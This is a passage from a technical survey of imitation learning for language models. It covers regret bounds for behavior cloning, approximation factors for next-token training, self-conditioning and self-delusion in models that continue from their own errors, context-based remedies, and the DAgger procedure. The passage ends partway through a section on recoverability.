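So far we have taken the model's error as given. Foster and colleagues ask how small the error gets when a learner trains on $n$ demonstrations, and how it depends on $T$. They measure regret, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $J$ is now expected total reward rather than cost. The total reward lies between 0 and $R$. For a mathematics problem marked right or wrong, $R = 1$ regardless of the length of the solution. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$, which is the setting of the quadratic bound.

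The learner chooses from a set of policies $\Pi$, which for simplicity is finite. The main assumption is *realizability*: the expert's own policy is in the set. The learner picks the policy with the lowest total log loss. Since the log loss of a trajectory is the sum of its token losses, this is also the policy that makes the observed trajectories most probable as wholes. In statistical terms, the learner is doing maximum likelihood estimation of a distribution over trajectories, and standard theory gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

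$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum (\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q})^2$ over all trajectories. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when a policy gives zero probability to something the expert does. The length $T$ doesn't appear on the right side because each demonstration counts as one sample, regardless of how many tokens it has.

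The second step goes from distance to reward, and it is simplest for an expert who takes one definite action in each state. A policy that makes the expert's choices all the way through earns the expert's reward, and one that departs anywhere loses at most $R$. Regret is therefore at most $R$ times the probability of at least one departure. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, expert and policy visit the same states until the first departure, so this probability is the same in the expert's states and in the policy's own. Foster and colleagues show that it is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, which leads to

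$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the right side is 0.014. The learner's success rate is then within 1.4 percentage points of the expert's, whether solutions take 50 tokens or 5,000.

Length can still enter through the size of $\Pi$. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one set of parameters determines its behavior at every step. Suppose instead that a learner chose a separate policy for each step, from 1,000 options each time. It would have $1{,}000^T$ combinations, and $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$. For a fixed number of demonstrations and a deterministic expert, the regret bound grows with length as follows:

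| | Shared parameters | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most a constant | No growth | $T$ |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | $T$ | $T^2$ |

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so one replaces $|\Pi|$ with the number of policies needed to approximate all the others closely. The approximation must be more precise as the length $T$ grows, but for the simpler parametric classes that Foster and colleagues analyze, this adds at most a logarithmic dependence on $T$.

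People do not write ordinary text deterministically, and the guarantee is weaker for a random expert. The main term in the error bound is then of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's reward varies because of its own random choices. Since $\sigma^2$ never exceeds $R^2$, the bound still does not depend on length when grading is right-or-wrong. But it now shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. When every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed may grow as $T^2$, even with shared parameters.

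### Control tasks, an Atari game and brackets

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained imitators on tasks whose length they could vary. They recorded an expert network's actions, then trained a randomly initialized network with the same architecture on the recordings. The shared architecture ensures realizability, meaning that the imitator can represent the expert's policy. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average total reward was about 1 at every length.

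As episode length increased from 50 to 500 steps, regret barely changed in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk. It fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider, perhaps because a longer recording contains more examples of the same kind of decision. Held-out log loss in Walker2d also closely tracked the policy's actual reward. That relationship isn't guaranteed, since perplexity was a poor guide to GPT-2's error on prefixes it had generated.

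The result was less favorable on the language task, where a small GPT-2-style transformer had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret rose as the required completion got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task rather than to accumulating errors, because longer strings need a more complex expert and therefore a larger $\Pi$. Their rough measure of complexity, the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, did rise with length. In a driving game, both regret and this product rose only mildly.

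The explanation is plausible, but two tasks that fall in the expected order are weak evidence for it. The explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, since one could attribute almost any growth in regret to a more complex expert. Bracket strings also have a definite right answer at the end, unlike much of natural language.

### Whether access to the expert would help

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every $n$ and $T$ there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which any learner has an expected regret of at least $cT/n$, for some constant $c$. The bound applies even to learners that can ask the expert for the right action in every state they reach, as the algorithm DAgger does, and even if a single wrong action reduces the expected total reward by at most 1. So without further assumptions, online access to the expert can't improve on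 cloning with log loss.

A simple example gives the same rate. Suppose one episode in $n$ starts in a rare state and stays there, and the two candidates differ only in that state. There is about a 37% chance that none of $n$ episodes starts in that state, in which case the learner can only guess between the candidates. A wrong guess leads to a loss of 1 at each of $T$ steps, in one episode out of $n$. Letting the learner query the expert doesn't help, because the learner never reached the state it needed to ask about.

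This seems to conflict with the many practical successes of interactive training. Foster and colleagues note that those studies typically didn't isolate the effect of the loss function, and that several of the early ones used losses other than log loss. They also describe cases where interaction does help, such as when each step has separate parameters. In another case, which they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right response to any first action is simple. A cloning algorithm has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas an interactive learner can act badly at first and learn the correction.

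*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived reason. It keeps the realizability assumption but lets the demonstrations contain mistakes. At each step, with probability $\eta$, the demonstrator's action comes from a noise distribution, and the learner should match the expert without the noise. With $\eta = 0.01$, only 0.7% of 500-step demonstrations are free of noise, so the late states of a clean run hardly appear in the data. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs can grow exponentially with the length $T$, as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert on its own trajectories, a number polynomial in $T$ is enough. This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to a learner trying to match the policy that produced the data.

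### When no available model matches the author

Realizability is a strong assumption for language. No finite network reproduces everybody who wrote the web exactly, and a small student usually can't reproduce a large teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop it and ask how close the learner gets to the best model it could have chosen:

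$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P_\pi, P_{\pi^*}) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}.$$

$C$ is the approximation factor. If it were a small constant, errors would grow with length only as much as is unavoidable given the best model's limitations. Rohatgi and colleagues show that for next-token prediction with log loss, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$.

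Text length can affect which model log loss selects. In an example with 500-token texts, Model 1 copies the author perfectly on 99% of prompts but loses 2 nats at every token on the rest, so its training loss is $0.01 \times 500 \times 2 = 10$ nats. Model 2 loses 0.01 nats at every token of every text, for a total of 5 nats. Log loss selects Model 2, however much data there is. Yet Model 1's total variation from the author is at most 0.01, while Model 2's is about 0.9 if its small errors are independent of one another. The two measures disagree because log loss adds up Model 1's losses at every token of a failed text, while total variation counts that text as at most one failure.

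Whether Model 1 is better depends on what the texts are for. Total variation equals the regret under the worst-case grader with scores between 0 and 1, and that grader might penalize a slight statistical difference that no reader would notice. Model 2 is the closer of the two by forward KL. The choice of measure also matters to the theory. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Xu and colleagues that ordinary cross-entropy training achieves a constant approximation factor under forward KL.

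With log loss, the factor can also be unbounded. If the best model gives zero probability to a token that occurs even once in the data, the model's loss is infinite and the learner rejects it. When no token is more than $W$ times as probable under the author as under any candidate model, the factor is roughly $T \log W$. In distillation, the learner has access to the teacher's probabilities, and mixing a little of them into the student's probabilities inside the logarithm removes the dependence on $W$ but not the factor of $T$.

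Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that any method that fits the steps one at a time by summing a loss per token has, on some task, an error larger than the best model's by a factor at least proportional to $T$, even with unlimited data. This result is limited in practice because the proof gives each step its own parameters, unlike a transformer, and because the best model's error is only $2^{-T}$. At 50 tokens that is about $10^{-15}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 50. With log loss, however, the factor also grows with $T$ when the best model's error is of ordinary size.

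A constant factor is possible in principle. The *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics, compares candidate models in pairs. For each whole response, it takes the ratio of the two models' probabilities and passes it through a function that stays between −1 and 1. It then picks the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad. A failed text counts against Model 1 by at most 1, rather than by 1,000 nats. But the method is impractical for a large network because it has to search over pairs of models and its objective doesn't split into a sum over tokens.

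There may be no efficient substitute. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple class of models that apply a softmax to fixed features of the text. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor for this class if learning parities with noise, a problem on which some cryptography relies, is as hard as cryptographers believe. This result doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{T}$, and it doesn't cover distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about $T/K$, though its running time rises steeply with $K$.

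### When the data cover the model's own prefixes

Another way to proceed is to assume something about the prefixes the model reaches. Suppose that at every step the model reaches each prefix at most $C_{\text{cov}}$ times as often as the author does. Then

$$L_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{cov}} \cdot L_{\text{train}}(\pi),$$

because every term in the deployment loss also appears in the training loss with at least $1/C_{\text{cov}}$ of the weight. In the toy example $C_{\text{cov}}$ is infinite, since the author never writes BB. If the author wrote a second B once in a thousand times after the first, the model would reach BB a hundred times as often as the author. The training loss would now depend on what the model does after BB, though with only a hundredth of the weight.

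Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, use a similar condition for a more detailed bound. Here $q$ is the teacher, $\pi$ the student and $d_q$ the teacher's prefixes averaged over all positions:

$$\frac{L_{\text{deploy}} - L_{\text{train}}}{T} \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_q}\Big[\sum_a \kappa(a \mid s)\,|\Delta(a \mid s)| + C_2 \Big(\sum_a |\Delta(a \mid s)|\Big)^2\Big].$$

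$\Delta(a \mid s)$ is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability of token $a$. The weight $\kappa(a \mid s)$ is the extra loss from forcing token $a$ at prefix $s$ and letting the teacher write the rest. It is large where the next token has to be exact, as with a plus or minus sign in a derivation. Wang and colleagues call such a position a bridge. They call a position a garden if the weight is small because different tokens would work equally well, such as "great" and "excellent".

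The bound is too large to be useful as a numerical guarantee. The constant $C_2$ contains the coverage factor, $T(T-1)$ and the inverse square of the smallest token probability. With 100,000 possible tokens and texts of 500 tokens, the last two factors alone multiply to more than $10^{15}$. The first term is more informative because it shows that two errors of equal size in training can have very different effects in deployment.

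An experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter student to match a teacher's full next-token probabilities, then added the teacher's sampled tokens as a second target. This worsened the student's fit on the teacher's prefixes but reduced its exposure bias by more than enough to compensate. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 51.9 to 53.6.

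Liu and colleagues apply a coverage condition to whole texts, requiring that no text be more than $e^B$ times as probable under any candidate student as under the teacher. They measure the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions of texts. By the chain rule, this is the sum of the next-token reverse KLs on the student's own prefixes, so it directly measures how far the student departs from the teacher in deployment. They prove that a learner can find a student whose reverse KL is within a factor proportional to $B$ of the best candidate's, plus an error that shrinks with more data. Under good coverage, the learner can do this using only texts written by the teacher, without having the student generate any during training.

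But coverage tends to get worse with length, because the ratio for a text is a product over its tokens. If a student gives each token of a 500-token text 1.01 times the probability the teacher does, it will write that text about 145 times as often as the teacher. In general, $B$ can grow in proportion to $T$, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How these results fit with the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound comes from multiplying the probability of ever departing from the expert, which is at most $eT$, by the largest possible cost afterwards, which is $T$. All the later results are consistent with this bound but start from different assumptions.

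| Result | Assumption that changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule and Pinsker | The total cost of a text has a fixed limit | The second factor no longer grows with $T$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Log loss, with realizability and shared parameters | $n$ demonstrations limit $eT$ itself |
| Sriraman and colleagues | The target is better than the demonstrations | Cloning can need exponentially more data |
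| Rohatgi and colleagues | No available model matches the expert | A factor of $T$ returns for token-by-token training |
| Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | The expert's data cover the model's prefixes | Training loss limits deployment loss, up to a coverage factor |

The second row is the least obvious. Ross and Bagnell hold $e$ fixed as $T$ grows, but under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues, a fixed number of demonstrations keeps $eT$ roughly constant, so $e$ falls as the demonstrations get longer. Suppose there are enough demonstrations to keep $eT$ at 0.01. At 100 steps, $e$ is 0.0001 and $eT^2$ is 1. At 1,000 steps, $e$ is 0.00001 and $eT^2$ is 10. The quadratic bound holds at both lengths, but its value grows only in proportion to $T$.

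For a real language model, $e$ can't keep falling in this way if the architecture can't represent the author's distribution. If the model's KL divergence from the author stays at 0.2 nats per token, Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance reaches 1 by the tenth token and no longer rules anything out. The model's texts may still be good, but that depends on how it continues the unfamiliar prefixes it reaches.

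## Why a model's own mistakes lead to further mistakes

A model is often more likely to make a mistake when it has already made one, so assuming a constant error rate is a simplification. One reason is that mistakes in written text come in clusters, so a model that predicts text well will predict more of them after the first. Another is that people usually rely on information they don't include in the text. A model trained on their writing learns to infer that information from their words, and when it generates text, it draws the same inferences from words it picked randomly.

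### Errors that predict more errors

Suppose 90% of the worked solutions in a training set come from careful writers, who get 1% of their lines wrong, and the other 10% come from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. The first line of a new solution then has a $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 3.9%, chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and the chance that the next line is wrong rises to 23%. After two wrong lines, the chance of another is nearly 30%.

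These predictions are correct for text that people wrote, and training rewards them. But when the model writes the solution itself, a wrong line may just be an unlucky sample. The prefix looks the same as one from a careless writer, so the model continues it as a careless writer would, even if it could have got the next line right.

In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) studied an early case, GPT-2's repetition loops. Under greedy decoding, 93% of its passages fell into a loop. They cut off 50 passages where the loop began and compared each with the human original. They could tell which was GPT-2's 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the text had often gone wrong before it started to repeat. Once a loop had begun, repetition made further repetition more likely.

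### The running-sum experiments

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and reports the new total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

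The success-length formula already predicts that long tasks fail more often than short ones, but here the accuracy of each turn fell too. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the new total follows from the last total the model reported, whether or not that total was right. A mistake that carries forward isn't counted again, so the drop in accuracy means the models were making new mistakes more often as the task went on.

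A longer context could by itself cause this decline in accuracy. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If none of the earlier answers is wrong, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors must be the cause, because the length has not changed. The researchers found both effects and call the second one *self-conditioning*.

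When the history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size, and open models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Those same models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at continuing whatever pattern its context contains, which helps when the earlier answers are correct and hurts when they are wrong.

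Models that reason before answering mostly avoided the problem. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode trained with reinforcement learning, and in this mode their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma3 models that were only asked to think step by step still became less accurate as the error rate in their history rose.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text with more of the same. Or the benefit may come from the software deleting the thinking models' earlier reasoning, so that they start each turn fresh. Their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. The Gemma3 models kept their earlier reasoning in the context, because they stopped reasoning without it. The comparison therefore changes both the training and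 the history, so it can't separate their effects.

A separate test measured how many additions a model could do when given many words in a single turn, with a required accuracy of 80%. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, the largest open models could not do more than six. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the paper's scores for named models are out of date.

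The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated agent failures for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online store, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. An agent that can't do the task may also repeat itself, so these shares could overstate the effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a larger collection of 2,518 agent runs, in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. That pattern fits a low recovery rate, but it doesn't show that the first mistake caused the later ones, which the artificial histories showed only for the running-sum task.

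### Recognition, calculation and counting

A wrong answer in the context can also cause further errors more directly, when the model copies it and continues from it. The running-sum scores deliberately exclude these copied errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured them using a task with three separately scored parts. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records processed so far and the sum of two numbers, or flag a duplicate if the record's code had already appeared.

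Over 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps, and the error rate for processing the current record stayed at about 0.4%. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first recognition error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of this increase comes from the test's design, because a code can't recur after a gap of 300 steps until late in the run. At gaps of 5 and 40 steps, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on. But the number of new records it wrongly flagged as duplicates rose from 1 of 3,860 to 39 of 3,740.

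Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, recognition still got worse in the second half. This is weak evidence, because the check included just five late errors on each of two machines.

The counter was easy to corrupt, though. In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each of those later steps would be correct under the running-sum scoring, since the model had added one to its previous value, so its error rate per step had not risen even though every count it wrote was wrong. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record also made the counter fail in every run, but had a far smaller effect on how the model processed the current record.

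### Wrong turns in conversation

In a conversation, a model's first mistake is often to answer too early. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that normally come in one message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one task, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the model answers before the user mentions melting, it will say three hours. It then has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, which is five hours.

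Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were split across several messages instead of given all at once. The rewording of the instructions explains little of this drop, because models given the same pieces in a single bulleted message kept 95% of their original score. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. Even at a temperature of zero, a gap of around 30 points remained.

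The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The running-sum result was different, but in that task a model can ignore its earlier answers and add up all the numbers again. In these conversations the reasoning models' replies were 33% longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies contain more assumptions. Those assumptions stay in the conversation, where the model can confuse them with what the user asked for.

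Laban and Hayashi also found that models rely too heavily on their earlier attempts and give too little weight to the middle of the conversation. The models they tested are now old, but the problem persists. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar decline in question answering, with and without a search system that supplies documents. The models with the highest scores were not always the most robust.

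Comparing single-message conversations with multi-message ones doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own replies, because the user's messages change too. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this effect directly in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* by removing the model's replies from the history of similar mathematics conversations. Accuracy partly recovered, so the replies account for some of the loss.

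Huang and colleagues also looked for harmful carry-over in real conversations, such as code settings or invented facts that reappear where they don't belong. A second model, acting as judge, found it in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases they retested, so length can't be the whole cause. The perfect result is less striking than it looks, though, because a model can hardly carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there.

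### A choice mistaken for evidence

A model can also go wrong when its text contains no obvious error. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. An expert who knows where the prize is picks the right box 90% of the time. A light then shows "full" or "empty" for the chosen box and is correct 80% of the time. The training data include the expert's choices and what the light showed, but not what the expert knew.

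A model trained on these recordings now takes the expert's place. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random. Say it picks A, and the light shows "empty". In the recordings, the probability that the prize is in A after these two events is

$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \text{picked A, "empty"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

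The 0.9 and the 0.1 are in the formula because the expert's choice is evidence about the prize. The model's choice is not, since it was random. Leaving those two factors out gives

$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid do(\text{pick A}), \text{"empty"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.20.$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks an intervention, which is an action set without regard to the hidden fact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain *self-delusion*. A model that has learned the recordings perfectly will continue as if the prize is in A with probability 69%, when the correct figure is 20%. If the expert would normally pick again at this point, the model picks A again 65% of the time, but with the correct inference it would do so 26% of the time.

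Further "empty" results make the model's error larger. If the expert's slips and the light's errors are independent from round to round, each choice of A multiplies the model's odds in favor of A by 9, while each "empty" divides them by only 4. After two rounds of picking A and seeing "empty", the model's probability for A has risen to 84%, while the correct probability has fallen to 6%.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert picks the best one 60% of the time. Each time an imitator that treats its own choices as evidence plays a machine and loses, it doubles the odds it gives to that machine being the best, relative to any other machine. In two of their three sample runs, such an imitator settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions,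 it ended up mostly playing the best one.

For a language model, the hidden fact might be what the author of a text had read or intended. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In its training data, people who named an author generally knew the name, so the model goes on to add claims that fit Maxwell being the author.

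The earlier example of careful and careless writers fits the same formula. The hidden fact is how careful the writer is. Self-conditioning may therefore be a kind of self-delusion, in which the model's own mistake counts as evidence about how careful the writer is. The running-sum experiments don't show whether this happens, because a network that only copied patterns from its context would give similar results.

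### Why more demonstrations do not help

For the recordings, 69% is the right answer, and more recordings would only make the estimate more precise. The model needs examples of what happens when someone picks a box without knowing where the prize is, and the recordings contain none.

The right answer also depends on whether the prize or the choice came first, which the recordings don't show. Suppose that in a second game the expert picks a box at random and a machine then puts the prize in that box 90% of the time. The choices, the light and the prizes would follow exactly the same statistics as before, but picking A now makes the prize more likely to be there, so 69% is the correct answer for the model too. Because the two games produce identical records, no amount of data or computing power can determine which answer is right without an assumption about which came first.

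This explains how a model whose policy matches the expert's at every prefix can still fail, even though the chain rule for KL divergence holds. The chain rule argument compared texts written entirely by the author with texts written entirely by the model. If an environment adds replies, the argument holds only if those replies have the same probabilities for both, given the same history. A hidden fact breaks this condition, so the model's sessions differ from the expert's. After picking A, the expert sees "empty" 26% of the time, but a model that guessed sees it 50% of the time.

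If no environment responds to its output, a perfect model produces text with the same statistics as the text it was trained on. Its claims may still be false, because the model has not checked them against the world as the human writers did. For example, it could attribute a paper to Maxwell when someone else wrote it, on a page that is otherwise typical of pages about papers.

Self-delusion doesn't arise if the expert acted only on information that the model also has. If the prompt states where the prize is, the expert's choice adds no evidence about its location, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when later observations are informative enough. If the light were right 99% of the time, the model's estimate after one "empty" would be 8% instead of the correct 1%, a much smaller gap than between 69% and 20%. The effect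 should therefore be weak where tools return clear results, and stronger where the model must rely mostly on its own text.

A similar failure, *causal confusion*, can arise from information the model can observe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving program whose input includes the car's brake indicator. In recordings, the indicator is on when the driver has just braked, and the driver often continues braking, so the program may learn to brake whenever the indicator is on. Its own braking then turns the indicator on, which triggers more braking.

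### Training on the model's own interactions

The training data lack cases where the model itself made the choice. Ortega and colleagues propose collecting them with an expert who knows the hidden fact. The model picks a box, and its choice goes into the history. The expert then states what they would have done, and the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. After the model has picked A at random and seen "empty", the prize is in A only 20% of the time, and the expert's answers reflect this. The model therefore learns to switch boxes. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger's advantage shrinks as a model gets closer to copying the expert exactly. When the expert knows a fact hidden from the model, the model needs these answers however well it copies.

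The model can also learn from results, without an expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five with random ones. The experts in the training data knew the full code, so a small transformer trained on their games learned that the lock opens once the last switches have moved. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on its own games and labeled as failures those in which the lock stayed shut. The extra training made the model better at predicting whether the lock would open, and the KL divergence between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 nats. It barely improved the model's play, raising the share of games in which it opened the lock from 16.3% to 17.1%.

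The failure labels are essential because if a model trains on its own text and nothing from outside marks the errors, the new data repeat its old mistakes as facts. Ortega and colleagues warn that this would only confirm the model's delusions. Neither paper measures self-delusion in a full-size language model, so we don't know what share of real errors it causes.

Training on a model's own turns has worked well for conversations that reveal a task gradually. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) first taught models to ask for missing facts instead of guessing. Each model then wrote its own replies through a conversation and learned to match the final-answer probabilities of its original version, which received all the facts in one message. In five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this closed between 75% and 100% of the gap in performance on school mathematics problems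 between receiving the facts gradually and receiving them all at once. The gap therefore did not come from a lack of mathematical ability, at least in these models.

### Remedies that change the context

People who use a finished model can't retrain it, but they can change what it conditions on, most simply by shortening the history. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running sum, accuracy improved markedly, and the fewer turns they kept, the more it improved. This task suits the method unusually well because the last total is the only part of the history required to compute the next one.

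Real conversations also depend on their history less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues found that 36% of follow-up messages made sense without anything that came before. Replacing each of the model's past replies with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the replies in full, according to a GPT-5 judge. Keeping only the latest exchange often did about as well as keeping the full history. Removing all the model's replies lowered quality a little, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it a lot.

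Other remedies add text that restates the facts. Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user repeat earlier requirements, once at the end or in every message. Serval put the exact count before each record in the ledger task, in runs where irrelevant text was also disrupting the counter.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan. They stopped each agent at that point, edited its history, and let another model take over. In one version, they added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value. In another, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one.

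| Change to the context | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all requirements at the end | GPT-4o's average score on four tasks | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| Repeat earlier requirements in every message | Same | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| Give the exact count before every record | Runs with a counter error, out of 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Add a truthful note about the error | Remaining entries checked that ended up correct | 51% | 66% |
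| Rewrite the error as a success | Same | 50% | 44% |

Repeating the requirements helped, but much of the gap remained, since GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it got the whole task at once. The better version is also hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

The reminders of the count worked only when they were repeated constantly. A single reminder after the first error kept the count correct to the end of the run in 4 of the 15 runs where Serval could test it. In 5 others it had no visible effect, and the model continued from its own wrong value. Filler text of the same length didn't help, so the benefit did not come from the added length. The experimenter supplied the correct count, but a deployed system would need its own reliable source for it.

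The last two rows of the table show a limit to deleting errors from a history. If an error has changed something outside the text, deleting it from the history removes the evidence that something needs fixing. The new model may have treated the rewritten entry as finished work, though Pakhomov and colleagues leave other explanations open because the two edits also differed in position and apparent author. They found the same pattern in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. When an action had not taken effect, the success rate was 28% after a message that it had succeeded and 45% after a message that it had failed. When the action had taken effect, the rates were 49% and 38%, respectively.

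Asking the model to check its own work was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new addition. This helped the Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then fell faster than before. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7%. The strongest model's errors were probably harder, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it is worse at checking. But the comparison suggests that self-checking may help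 least with the errors that remain as models improve, and fixing these requires information from a test, a tool or another outside source.

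## Correcting a learner on the states it reaches itself

An expert can supply the missing information during training, if someone shows the expert the situations the model gets into. The standard procedure for this is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 and tested it on video games and handwriting. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings. This is ordinary behavior cloning.
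2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add these states, with the expert's answers as labels, to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the combined data and return to step 2.

After the last round, one keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert still provides the labels, as in behavior cloning, but the states now come from the policy instead of the expert. In the toy example, a model that writes BB in 5% of its rollouts would soon have examples of that prefix, each labeled with the author's A. The three models that behave differently after BB would then have different training losses.

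In a racing game, extra recordings did not help a cloned controller. DAgger used one lap of labeled driving per round, or about 1,000 images, and its controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

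Ross and colleagues also let the expert make half of the moves in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. In the Mario game this raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. A weak policy can spend a whole run stuck in one place, and an expert who occasionally frees it makes the data more varied.

### Recoverability

Labels on the learner's own states improve the quadratic bound only if mistakes are repairable. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then letting the expert finish the task. The *recoverability* of the task is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's cost:

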